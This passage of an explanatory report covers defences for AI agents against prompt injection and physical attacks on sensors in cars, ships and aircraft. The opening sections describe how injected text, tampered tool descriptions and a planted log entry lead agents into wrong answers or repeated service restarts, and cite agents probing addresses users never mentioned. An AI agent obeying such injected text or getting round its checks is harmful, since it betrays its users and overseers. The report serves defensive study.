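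*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds the same limit in two-model designs generally, where an injection cannot add an action but can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. A false tool result that contains no instructions therefore gets through. The design also depends on correct labels. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) that these systems usually trust whatever the user types, so a stranger's text is wrongly labeled as trusted when a user pastes it in.

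### What separation costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated applications, using the model GPT-4o. Attackers succeeded 152 times against an undefended agent and never against FIDES. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking. The "Labels alone" agent enforces the same rules without hiding any data.

| Application | No defence | Labels alone | FIDES |
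|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of the lost tasks require the agent to let an outsider's text decide what it does. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is designed to prevent. Other failures were the model's own mistakes, such as mixing up variable names. A more capable model made fewer of them. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

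Estimates of how many tasks agents complete under CaMeL, a related design from Google and ETH Zurich, differ widely. Narisetty and colleagues cite its developers' own result on AgentDojo, where the agent completed 77% of tasks, against 84% without a defence. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, measured 42.5% against 86.0% on the same benchmark. On AgentDyn, where an agent has to change its plan as it learns more, CaMeL completed none of the tasks, compared with 68.3% for the undefended agent. The developers used a stronger reasoning model, and Du's team, which includes researchers at Perplexity, was promoting a rival system. Even so, a design that fixes the plan in advance will struggle with tasks that require changing it.

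RATION is less strict. It takes some limits from the user's request, such as who may receive an email, and adds others based on how earlier agents did similar tasks. On AgentDyn, it completed 63.3% of tasks when there were no attacks. When there were attacks, 1.4% succeeded, compared with 53.7% with no defence.

RATION's limits also helped when nobody was attacking. In one test, agents asked for a web page that didn't exist. Undefended agents responded unsafely in 83.3% of runs, for example by probing addresses the user hadn't mentioned. With RATION, none did, and every task that ran without such an error still succeeded.

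Neither design stops every attack. On DTap, a harder benchmark where an automated attacker writes the injections, 16.5% of attacks succeeded against RATION and 28.4% against CaMeL, compared with 38.7% against the undefended agent. When Du and colleagues tailored attacks to RATION, most of the successful ones altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION assumes are genuine. Restoring the original descriptions cut the success rate from 12–16% to 1.2%. Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested most such designs only on fixed sets of attacks, the method that once made trained defences look stronger than they were.

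### How sure a system must be before it acts

None of these designs corrects a false reading that contains no instructions. For that case, engineers can set a threshold, the lowest probability at which the system may act. Let p be the probability that a hypothesis is true. Let B be the benefit of acting if it is true and C the cost of acting if it is false, both compared with doing nothing. Acting pays on average when

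pB > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

In the obstacle example, with a 2% chance of forgery, a detection raised the probability of an obstacle to 32%. The table applies the formula to three ways a car could respond, using illustrative values. Slowing has a smaller benefit because it prevents fewer collisions.

| Response | Benefit if the obstacle is real | Cost if it isn't | Threshold |
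|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Brake hard | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| Swerve off the road | 100 | 300 | 75% |

At 32%, the car should slow down or brake, but it shouldn't swerve. Because of the evidence limit, neither a better detector nor more detections over the same channel would raise the probability to 75%. Before the car leaves the factory, the designer can therefore rule out swerving based on this channel alone.

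If a second detector on a separate channel is as good as the first, and attackers forge the two channels independently, agreement between the detectors raises the probability to about 96%.

The threshold also depends on whether the system can undo its action. Suppose wrongly deleting a customer's account does 99 times as much harm as a correct deletion does good. The threshold is then 99%. If the company keeps deleted accounts recoverable for 30 days, a mistake may do no more harm than a correct deletion does good, and the threshold falls to 50%.

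An attacker who chooses when to act can make forgery much more likely than 2%. The rule that untrusted text must not trigger consequential actions deals with this by treating the chance of forgery as 100%. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so reading the text doesn't change the odds. A stranger's email therefore can't justify a payment that the system had no reason to make before reading it.

B and C are also estimates, and people disagree about them. The formula still helps because designers who use it must state, before an attacker finds out, how bad a mistake would be.

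### Slowing, stopping and switching

Machines that move need something safe to do while the evidence is uncertain. Slowing down has little downside and gives other sensors time to get a better view, so a car can start slowing on weak evidence and brake harder if the evidence gets stronger. Al-Eryani's network monitor applies the same idea when it hands control to a simpler program.

Navigation needs a fallback too. An aircraft that distrusts its satellite position can use inertial sensors and ground radio beacons, and a ship can use radar and bearings on landmarks. Inertial sensors can give a crew or a program time to find another source, but they drift too much to replace one for a whole journey.

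Designers can also make some limits independent of sensor readings. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure in a tank gets too high, whatever pressure the control system registers. It therefore protects against a forged "all clear", which would not trigger a rule that depends on an alarm.

Stopping isn't always safe. A car can pull over but shouldn't halt on a railway crossing, and an aeroplane has to keep flying until it can land. The fallback may also be easier to deceive than the main system. If a receiver switches to an unauthenticated signal whenever someone jams the authenticated one, an attacker can jam the authenticated signal and forge the other.

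Software can do the equivalent of slowing down by saving an email as a draft instead of sending it, or moving a file to a recycle bin instead of deleting it. In OpenAI's ChatGPT, a check called Safe Url detects when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the assistant to find another way.

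### Asking a person first

Many engineers want a second confirmation before a system takes an action that nobody can undo. In May 2026, security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre. According to TechInformed, the agencies want a person to approve high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. CyberScoop reports that they also want system designers to decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, someone could persuade it not to ask.

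People who approve many requests soon stop reading them. Suppose someone sees 100 requests a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. They could correctly approve every request for about 100 working days, on average, before the first malicious one arrives. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded approvers may let unsafe actions through, and Costa and colleagues note that attackers can also deceive the approver.

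Asking for approval less often helps. If only two of those 100 daily requests involve irreversible actions, and all the malicious requests are among them, an approver who sees only those requests gets one bad request in every 200. Each request should also show the actual recipient, amount or file. Ordinary software can supply these details, whereas a deceived agent would describe the action according to its false belief.

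A careful approver can still be deceived. Raghavan and Schneier describe a man who phoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, claimed to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search employees. Staff would have turned to these managers for a second opinion. The managers needed to check the caller's claim independently, for example by phoning the police station on a number they had looked up themselves.

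### Forged emergencies

A system that reacts to weak evidence of danger, like the cart that stops when its position sensors disagree, is easy for attackers to disrupt. Their false evidence only has to be strong enough to cross the system's lowest threshold for reacting.

Graded responses limit the damage from a false detection. The earlier example had 10,100 situations, of which 100 involved a real obstacle. The table compares a car that always brakes hard after a detection with one that only slows down, using the same illustrative benefits and harms.

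| Chance that the channel is forged | Net benefit of always braking hard | Net benefit of only slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,700 | 4,740 |
| 20% | −30,240 | 2,952 |

Braking hard is better than slowing down when forgeries are rare, but far worse than ignoring the detector when they are common. Slowing down is better than ignoring the detector in both cases. A car could therefore brake hard by default and switch to slowing down when alarms become suspiciously frequent, though an attacker might then send many false alarms to weaken its response to a real one. These comparisons are averages, and braking hard does much more harm when a lorry is close behind. An attacker can wait for the lorry, so the car needs to check behind it before choosing how hard to brake.

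Software agents face the same problem. Du and colleagues describe a planted log entry that leads an agent to restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for every restart, but together they keep the service offline. Checking each action separately misses this, so the cost C has to cover the whole series of actions, and the limit has to apply to the total.

RATION counts an agent's actions and interrupts when the total is higher than in 95% of similar past tasks. It then asks the agent to reconsider and raises the limit by half, so after three interruptions the limit is more than three times the original. This leaves room for unusual but honest work, but it also lets a persistent attacker continue unless the agent changes its mind. A fixed limit on restarts would stop the attack, but it would also stop an engineer's agent during a real failure that needed one more restart. When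 it reached the limit, the agent could leave the service alone and call the engineer.

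## Is the danger overstated? Laboratory attacks and the record from roads, ships and aircraft

Every defence described so far reduces accuracy, leaves tasks unfinished or causes needless braking. Whether it is still worthwhile depends largely on φ, the chance of forgery. The obstacle example assumed 2%, but sceptics think the real figure for most machines outside the laboratory is so small that a detector's false alarms matter more than forgeries.

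### Moving cars and simpler crimes

*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, an early sceptical paper published by Jiajun Lu and colleagues in 2017, argued that a car's movement limits the danger from altered road signs. Altered signs at the time were designed for one distance and angle, but an approaching car sees a sign from many. In the paper's experiments, a network correctly read most pictures of an altered stop sign taken from different positions. Lu and colleagues expected a car to misread such a sign only within a small range of distances.

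That argument didn't last, because attackers began to search for patterns that work across many distances and angles, such as the stickers the RP2 method produced a year later.

A second argument, that simpler attacks already exist, has held up better. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can saw through the post or put a bag over the sign. Both methods work on every make of car and on human drivers, and neither requires mathematics. An adversarial sticker mainly helps an attacker who wants to deceive machines without people noticing, and few criminals seem to need that.

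### Testing cars that people can buy

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reported the first large test of published sign attacks on commercial cars. The researchers borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Each car uses a camera to read signs and displays them to the driver. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to say which result belongs to which car.

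Outsiders can't see inside a manufacturer's software, so they usually design a sticker to fool a public model and hope it also works on the car. Researchers call this a transfer attack. Wang and colleagues recreated three published methods, including RP2, and ran each against two public models to make stickers meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign. Of the four cars they tested, one read only stop signs, two read only speed limits, and one read both. That made five pairings of car and sign, each tested with three methods and two models, for 30 tests in all. The team drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons.

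In 28 of the 30 tests, the car displayed the right sign on every pass. In the other two, it missed the stop sign on all three passes. The average success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks. The method with the best published figure, 89.8%, had worked on a commercial car in its own paper but didn't work on any of these four cars.

This is good evidence that published success rates don't apply to cars on sale. It is weaker evidence that the cars are safe, because an attacker doesn't pick stickers at random. Both successes were against the same car, so the average is a poor measure of the risk to its owner. An attacker could rent that model, try stickers in private and use only one that works, just as someone attacking an AI agent can test messages on a purchased copy.

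The number of test passes and the car's speed also matter. A sticker that works on half of all passes would still fail three times in a row one time in eight. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign. At 30 mph it takes less than four, which gives the camera far fewer chances to read the sign correctly. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by the five brands that might make the four models, so it assumes that one model is representative of its whole brand.

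### What a car remembers

While looking for the reason for the low success rates, the team found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears, which changes how to score an attack. They showed a sign to a parked car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars stored its type and position until they passed the spot, whereas ordinary tracking software drops an object within about three seconds.

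This makes a real sign harder to hide, because the sticker has to work at every moment when the car might read the sign. It makes a fake sign easier to plant, because the car only has to fall for it once. Suppose the car gets n separate chances to read the sign, and the attack works on each with probability p. If the chances are independent, then

probability of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

probability of planting a fake one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

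For ten chances, the results are:

| Chance that the attack works each time | Hides a real sign | Plants a fake sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | practically 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | practically 100% |
| 99% | 90% | practically 100% |

In practice, a sticker that works at 30 metres will probably work at 29, so the chances aren't independent and the probabilities in the two columns are closer together. If an attack works either throughout a pass or not at all, both probabilities equal p and memory makes no difference. Still, when Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded 6.6% of the time or less, even though the attackers had full access to the model.

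Memory doesn't explain all the road test results. The one car without it resisted every sticker, and the car that missed the stop sign has it. Differences between the manufacturers' sign-reading models must also matter.

The tests on commercial cars also covered only attacks that hide signs. Hiding is the harder attack against cars that remember signs they have detected, so its low success rate is weak evidence about fake signs. Faking a sign can also be a simple crime, since a stolen stop sign would work. A fake would show the driver a wrong symbol in a car that only displays signs, but could cause sudden braking in one that acts on them.

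### Hiding a pedestrian from a LiDAR

Attacks on LiDAR used to face the same objection as early attacks on signs, because researchers had shown them only indoors or against vehicles moving at no more than 5 km/h from no more than 15 metres away. Sato and colleagues set out to answer that objection.

Sato and colleagues' main attack makes objects disappear. The attacker shines rapid infrared pulses at the sensor that are stronger than the genuine echoes, so the sensor measures those instead. Because the false pulses arrive at arbitrary moments, the sensor converts them into arbitrary distances. The points that would have outlined a person are scattered, and the software finds no object. Sato and colleagues compare this to jamming, but the car's software still gets a picture, and it treats the place where the person is standing as open road.

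The team placed a pedestrian beside a private test road, with the laser equipment ten metres away. A car with a LiDAR on its roof approached at up to 60 km/h, and the equipment automatically aimed at the sensor from up to 110 metres away. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. Without the attack, the same software always detected the pedestrian between 40 and 10 metres. The car needs about 20 metres to brake from that speed, not counting reaction time, so detecting the pedestrian at that point would be too late.

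The result was less clear for a newer LiDAR that codes its pulses. At 60 km/h, an adapted version of the attack hid the pedestrian every time while the car was more than 40 metres away, but only 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres. At that range, the software detected the pedestrian only 49% of the time even without an attack, so it is hard to tell what effect the laser had.

A person drove the car in all of these high-speed tests. To see whether software would act on the false readings, the team used a small development vehicle with an older LiDAR, controlled by the open-source driving program Autoware. The vehicle normally stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack, at up to 5 km/h, it drove into the car. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that existed only in its readings and did not move for as long as the attack continued.

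The fast test showed that a pedestrian can disappear from the sensor's data, and the slow test showed that software will act on such incomplete data. The team had no site where it could combine the two tests. In a system that relies on LiDAR, the two effects would probably occur together, since the software has no other source for the missing points, but that remains an inference.

The attack also requires a straight, flat road and an attacker who knows the height of the sensor, because the equipment turns only from side to side. Sato and colleagues reply that cars travel fast mainly on such roads. They call their equipment costly and acknowledge that companies such as Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, may have private countermeasures. The scattered points also form a distinctive pattern, which a car could learn to recognise and respond to by slowing down.

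Throwing a rock would be cheaper, but Sato and colleagues think the laser could appeal to an attacker who wants to undermine confidence in driverless cars by making them hit things, rather than just damage one car. A rival or saboteur could plausibly have that motive, though this doesn't show that such an attacker exists.

### Mirrors on the roadside

Cost is less of an obstacle in Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, who used ordinary mirrors worth about 60 US dollars. A mirror sends a laser beam off in a new direction, and the LiDAR assumes that light always travels straight out and back. If the beam never returns, the sensor registers nothing. If it bounces off the mirror, hits another object and returns the same way, the sensor places that object behind the mirror, at a distance of

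distance to the mirror + distance from the mirror to the object

For example, if a mirror 8 metres from the car reflects the beam onto a wall 5 metres from the mirror, the sensor registers something solid 13 metres away, where there may be nothing.

The researchers put a traffic cone four metres in front of a parked car and placed a 60 by 40 centimetre mirror between them. The cone disappeared from the LiDAR's readings at all four mirror angles tested. In the other experiment, a car approached a roadside array of mirror tiles at 8 km/h, and a cluster of false points appeared behind the mirrors. With two tiles the cluster was sparse, and with six it was roughly the size and shape of a vehicle. In further tests with a vehicle running Autoware, phantom objects led to emergency braking.

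Coded pulses offer little protection against mirrors, because the reflected light is the sensor's own. The attack is still far from being a danger at normal speeds. A person drove the car in the approach tests, so they show how the false points form but not how a driverless car would respond in traffic. Hiding an obstacle also requires placing a mirror in front of it, which itself obstructs the lane. Creating a phantom obstacle seems the more practical of the two attacks, since the mirror can stand on the pavement.

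The evidence of hostile attacks on cars comes from experiments like these, while investigations of real crashes have found more ordinary causes. In March 2026 the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that overreliance on automation had contributed to two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system. Two crashes can't rule out attacks. An infrared laser is invisible and leaves no mark on the road, so investigators would need the car's own sensor data to detect an attack that used one. The NTSB has asked for rules requiring driver-assistance systems to record crash data.

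### False positions at sea

Unlike road traffic, satellite navigation has a record of interference that was not staged for research. As soon as a ship's receiver accepts a false position, the ship broadcasts it publicly over AIS.

Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, studied these broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Their program flagged reports as impossible if they showed a speed above 60 knots, a position on land, or a jump of more than five kilometres from the ship's expected position. It counted an episode only if at least 70% of a ship's reports over half an hour were impossible. It then kept only places where several ships showed false movement at once, because a broken transmitter or a dishonest crew would affect only one ship.

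This left 31 zones. Thirteen match outside evidence of spoofing, such as incident reports. Another nine, including one in the Gulf of Mexico, have no such support but show patterns that are hard to explain otherwise. The evidence for the remaining nine is weaker. In all, 2,663 ships, under 1% of the total, had at least one episode. Half of the episodes lasted 40 minutes or less.

Jamming leaves gaps in such data, while spoofing produces false tracks that several ships share. In the Black Sea, ships appeared to sail in circles, and near Port Sudan they jumped onto straight lines tens of kilometres long. Off Gaza, many appeared at the same moment near Queen Alia airport in Jordan. Raymaker and colleagues think the airport positions were a side effect of defences against drones. An airport would be a sensible choice because many consumer drones have software that stops them flying near one.

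These counts are a lower bound, and they miss the cases that matter most to the argument about danger. The program ignores any shift of less than five kilometres, so it can't detect a spoofer who moves a position slowly enough to pass an inertial check. Nobody had tried to hide the spoofing it did find, and much of that was probably not aimed at ships.

Some crews also falsify their own positions. Raymaker and colleagues found between 16 and 215 vessels under sanctions that were probably doing so, depending on how strictly they counted. The tanker *Hyperion*, which governments later sanctioned for carrying Russian oil, seemed to be inland near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route reported normal positions. Sending a false position works better than switching the transmitter off, which would look suspicious to insurers and ports. The false position can deceive anyone who follows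 the ship by satellite, but not people close enough to see it.

The largest burst of interference came with the war in Iran. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports, citing the shipping-intelligence firm Windward, that interference disrupted more than 1,100 commercial ships in Gulf waters on 28 February 2026, within 24 hours of the first American and Israeli strikes. Ships falsely appeared to be at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land. Another firm, Lloyd's List Intelligence, counted only 655 affected vessels between the start of the war and 3 March. Both figures combine jamming with spoofing, and the gap between them suggests that the firms define an affected ship differently, so they are better read as a rough scale.

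Jamming and spoofing can be hard to tell apart because attackers often use them together. In Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*, Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, explains that powerful jamming first makes receivers lose the real satellites. The receivers then search for anything that looks like a satellite signal and find a louder false one. A crew may report jamming when the receiver is already giving a false position.

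### Which accidents interference caused

Interference can put a false position on a chart without causing an accident, and an accident in an area of interference may have another cause. The table arranges seven well-documented cases by how firmly the cause is established.

| Date | Event | Fault or interference | Strength of the evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Bulk carrier *Rosco Poplar* nearly runs aground on the Great Barrier Reef | False positions from one GPS unit | Official final report: probably a faulty antenna |
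| October 2023 | Ferry *Marco Polo* runs aground off Sweden | Loss of GPS after an equipment malfunction | Official final report: poor procedures on board |
| December 2024 | Bulk carrier *Meghna Princess* hits a rock near Ust-Luga, Russia | Jamming, spoofing or both | Press reports and a tracking map |
| May 2025 | Container ship *MSC Antonia* runs aground in the Red Sea | Spoofing | Several independent analyses, unconfirmed by the owner |
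| June 2025 | Tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collide | Interference of an unclear kind | Possible factor |
| January 2026 | At least seven ships off Los Angeles report impossible jumps | Probably a GPS test | Minutes of a harbour safety committee; no accident |
| May 2026 | Air ambulance crashes in New Mexico | Military jamming | Official preliminary report: jamming confirmed, its role still open |

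The two final reports concern equipment faults, not attacks. In the Swedish case, the ferry left its planned route after losing GPS, entered shallow water and struck a shoal. It continued and ran hard aground eleven minutes later, and the crew didn't at first realise what had happened. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025) attributes the accident to inadequate procedures for navigating without GPS, with the crew's reliance on a single method as a contributing cause. An attacker with a jammer could have set off the same events.

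The *Rosco Poplar* had three GPS units, and only one was wrong. The ship's navigation equipment displayed the false position anyway, and the ship came within 200 metres of grounding, according to *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (2024) from the ATSB, Australia's transport investigator. Extra GPS units help catch a false position only if something compares their readings.

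The grounding of the *MSC Antonia* is the strongest case of an accident caused by spoofing. The 75,000-ton ship was stuck for more than five weeks. Shortly before it grounded, its broadcast position jumped onto a straight line. Raymaker and colleagues found that the positions of ships near Port Sudan had jumped onto the same line of latitude in January 2025, matching to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about a metre. One of these ships was the bulk carrier *Charmous*, and at least 11 other vessels nearby showed the same shift at overlapping times. A fault on board the *Antonia* could hardly explain why its position jumped to the same latitude as theirs.

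This makes it nearly certain that the ship's receiver accepted a false position, but it doesn't show what the officers on the bridge did next. They may have followed the false track onto the reef, or recognised it and made a mistake while navigating without GPS. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reports that the owner had not publicly confirmed the cause, though several independent analyses agree on it.

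The other cases at sea are less certain. Bangladeshi media blamed jamming for the grounding of the *Meghna Princess*, but a map in The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Sent Bangladeshi Bulker Aground in Baltic* (2025) shows the ship's track crossing onto land, which jamming alone would not produce. The *Front Eagle* and the *Adalynn* collided at night, when other ships are only points of light. Inside GNSS considers interference a possible factor but also describes a familiar alternative, in which both crews try to avoid each other and turn the wrong way.

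Faragher is more confident. He attributes two groundings and one collision in 2025 to interference and puts their total cost at close to $100 million. If he is right, the accidents were expensive but few relative to the amount of interference.

In the Los Angeles case, GPS interference affected a busy port but did no damage. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, describe about an hour of disturbance on the night of 29 January, over an area more than 100 miles across. One container ship's reported speed briefly passed 100 knots. The weather was clear, the worst jumps in the ships' reported data lasted only minutes, and every ship reached port safely. Haley and Goward treat the incident as a warning because several ships were close together in a traffic lane, though a sceptic could as easily cite it as proof that crews can cope with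 interference.

### In the air

Aviation has far more reports of spoofing. FlightSafety International, a company that trains pilots, cites a US Federal Aviation Administration figure of about 900 a day worldwide in June 2025. The International Air Transport Association's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) lists flying into terrain, mid-air collision and runway accidents as the main risks.

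The New Mexico crash is the clearest recent case in which an official investigation has linked interference to deaths. On 14 May 2026, a Beech King Air on a medical flight hit a mountainside near Ruidoso, killing all four people on board. *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system* (Funk, 2026) reports that the military was jamming GPS in the area and that authorities had warned pilots to expect it. *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), a US Department of the Interior bulletin for its flight crews, says that the jamming "may have contributed" to the crew's loss of navigation.

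Given the order of events, something other than jamming may have caused the crash. According to AIN (2026), an aviation news service, the crew told controllers about eight minutes after take-off that they had lost GPS and needed a heading. Controllers asked the military to stop jamming, and the aircraft's position broadcasts returned to normal. Controllers later allowed the jamming to resume. The night was dark and moonless, but the crew then reported the airport in sight and accepted a visual approach, which meant flying by what they could see. The aircraft struck the mountains during that approach.

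John Cox, a retired airline pilot, said in the San Mateo Daily Journal's version of Funk's story that losing GPS should not cause a crash, so "there's got to be more to it than that". Three other aircraft reported GPS problems at about the same time. The crew could have used ground-based navigation aids, and the controller had been giving them headings towards the airport's instrument landing system.

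The jamming may have been a precaution against spoofing. Todd Humphreys, a navigation researcher who has taken part in tests at the nearby White Sands range, says in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* that some tests there use false GPS signals. The Army surrounds the range with powerful jammers to keep those signals from misleading civilian aircraft. He thinks the air ambulance probably met this jamming. If so, the Army had decided that pilots are safer with no position than with a false one, which is true only if the crew has another way to navigate and the time to use it.

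### Vehicles with nobody on board

Nearly all the ships and aircraft in these cases had crews, so the small number of accidents reflects how well crews and instruments work together rather than how well the instruments would do alone. An officer whose display shows the ship on an airport runway in Jordan knows at once that something is wrong, and can check by looking out of the window or at the radar.

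Small differences in how often somebody notices a false position would matter a great deal at this scale. As an illustration, if 1,100 ships received a false position in one day and crews failed to notice once in 1,000 times, about one ship would follow it. If the software on 1,100 unmanned ships failed to notice once in 50 times, 22 ships would follow it. Nobody knows either rate, because crews report accidents and sometimes interference, but not the many times an officer saw a false position and ignored it.

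The record doesn't show that software would do worse, though. Several of these cases involve people failing at things computers do well. The *Marco Polo*'s officers relied on a single method of navigation, and a simple program could have compared the *Rosco Poplar*'s three GPS units every second. Software can easily reject a false position that jumps five kilometres or implies a speed of 100 knots. But a crew has the advantage when the false position is plausible and only the view from the bridge contradicts it.

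For driverless cars, the most direct evidence is still the small test vehicle that hit an inflatable car and stopped for a wall that wasn't there. Operating experience can help estimate how common attacks are, but not how bad one would be. When n independent trips pass without an attack, statisticians put the likely upper limit on the rate at about 3/n, so a million trips without an attack would suggest a rate below about three per million. That limit assumes that future trips will resemble past ones. A new motive, such as a labour dispute over driverless taxis, or a cheap attack device that anyone could buy would quickly make that assumption false.

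Military drones have faced more deliberate interference than any other uncrewed vehicles. Hunt quotes Faragher calling jamming and spoofing an "easy, straightforward shield" against them, and armed forces keep using both despite the effect on civilian shipping. Ukraine's air force has regularly listed Russian attack drones as lost without being shot down, and it credits many of these losses to electronic warfare. Those tallies come from one side of the war and don't separate drones that lost their position from drones that followed a false one. These drones also have to fly long distances over hostile ground to a fixed target and can't usefully land when their position becomes doubtful, whereas a delivery drone over a friendly city can.

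## Do several sensors help when one attacker can reach them all?

A ship's officer who doubts the satellite position can check it against what they can see from the bridge, which whoever forged the signal probably hasn't changed. A driverless car can similarly compare its camera, LiDAR and radar, but this works only if an attacker who deceives one sensor has not also deceived the others.

In the obstacle example, if two otherwise perfect sensors are each forged independently 2% of the time, their agreement multiplies the odds of an obstacle by 2,500 and raises the probability to 96%. If one attacker always forges both together, they agree falsely 2% of the time. Their agreement then multiplies the odds by only 50, the limit for a single sensor, and the probability is 33%.

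Real attackers fall somewhere in between. Let φ be the chance that an attacker forges one sensor, and c the chance that they also forge the other when they do. Then

likelihood ratio of agreement = 1 / (φ × c)

| Chance that a forger of one sensor also forges the other (c) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 2,500 | 96% |
| 10% | 500 | 83% |
| 50% | 100 | 50% |
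| 100% | 50 | 33% |

A third sensor that the same attacker always reaches would change none of these figures.

### Which sensor wins?

Carmakers have argued for years about whether extra sensors help, though mostly in darkness and fog rather than against attackers. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras alone. In August 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that LiDAR and radar make cars less safe because disagreement between sensors creates ambiguity. Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025) quotes him as asking, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?"

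Tesla has other reasons too. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* recounts a 2019 presentation in which Andrej Karpathy, then the company's head of AI, pointed out that people drive with eyes and a brain, on roads built for human sight. Cameras were also far cheaper, adding perhaps $2,000 to the cost of a Tesla, while a driverless car from Waymo might have carried more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers. A cheap system can go into more cars, which then record more driving for the software to learn from.

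When two sensors measure the same distance, neither has to win. Suppose a camera puts the car in front 46 metres away, with a typical error of 4 metres, and a radar puts it 50 metres away, with a typical error of 2. The standard method weights each reading by the inverse of its squared error, which gives the camera 20% and the radar 80%:

estimate = 0.2 × 46 + 0.8 × 50 = 49.2 metres

typical error = √(0.2² × 4² + 0.8² × 2²) ≈ 1.8 metres

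The combined estimate is more accurate than either reading. Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur quoted by Electrek, makes this point against Musk.

But the weights are right only if engineers know how accurate each sensor is. If the radar's typical error near a metal bridge is really 10 metres, the same weights give an error of about 8 metres, twice that of the camera alone. Musk's complaint applies here, and even Electrek, which sharply criticises him, concedes that badly combined data add noise. In 2021 Musk told the site that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no such radar existed. Waymo's cars now carry six high-definition radars.

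Averaging doesn't help when one sensor detects an object and another detects nothing. The designer has to choose a rule, and that rule determines which kind of attack is easier. The table uses an assumed 2% chance that an attacker can fool each sensor.

| Rule | Inventing an obstacle, independent chances | Hiding an obstacle, independent chances | Either attack, if one attacker fools all sensors together |
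|---|---|---|---|
| Two sensors, brake if either detects something | 4% | 0.04% | 2% |
| Two sensors, brake only if both do | 0.04% | 4% | 2% |
| Three sensors, brake if at least two do | 0.12% | 0.12% | 2% |

Musk's question is therefore hardest for a car with two kinds of sensor, as Teslas had before 2021. A third kind can break the tie if it can detect the object.

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, argued for more sensors in a talk covered by Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026). He accepted that cameras are enough to roughly match a human driver or to assist one, but said that "weak sensing" makes safety gains level off too early for a car that must be much safer than a person. Each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much effort as the last, so fast early progress with cameras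 is a poor guide to where it will stop. He also acknowledged, in remarks quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), that more sensors add complexity.

Cameras provide colour and fine detail but lose much of it in darkness and glare. LiDAR measures shape directly and radar measures speed, and both supply their own illumination. Waymo's Dolgov showed a video of a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera picked up almost nothing while LiDAR clearly outlined a pedestrian. Mathews (2025), in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*, describes similar videos that Waymo executive Srikanth Thirumalai presented a year earlier. Waymo chose these examples, so they show that LiDAR can detect people whom cameras miss, but not how often it does. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo found while training its models that visibility was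 far better with all three sensors than with any of them removed.

Dolgov says that the sensors are "not backups to each other", which weakens them as a check against deception. Only the camera can read the words on a sign or the colour of a traffic light, so the car cannot check those readings against another kind of sensor. The signs that fooled driving models in earlier experiments would not have to fool a LiDAR.

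### Combining the sensors early or late

Software can combine data from several sensors at different stages. *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, a review by Khan, Islam and Hasan of 48 studies of attacks on driverless cars, distinguishes two main approaches.

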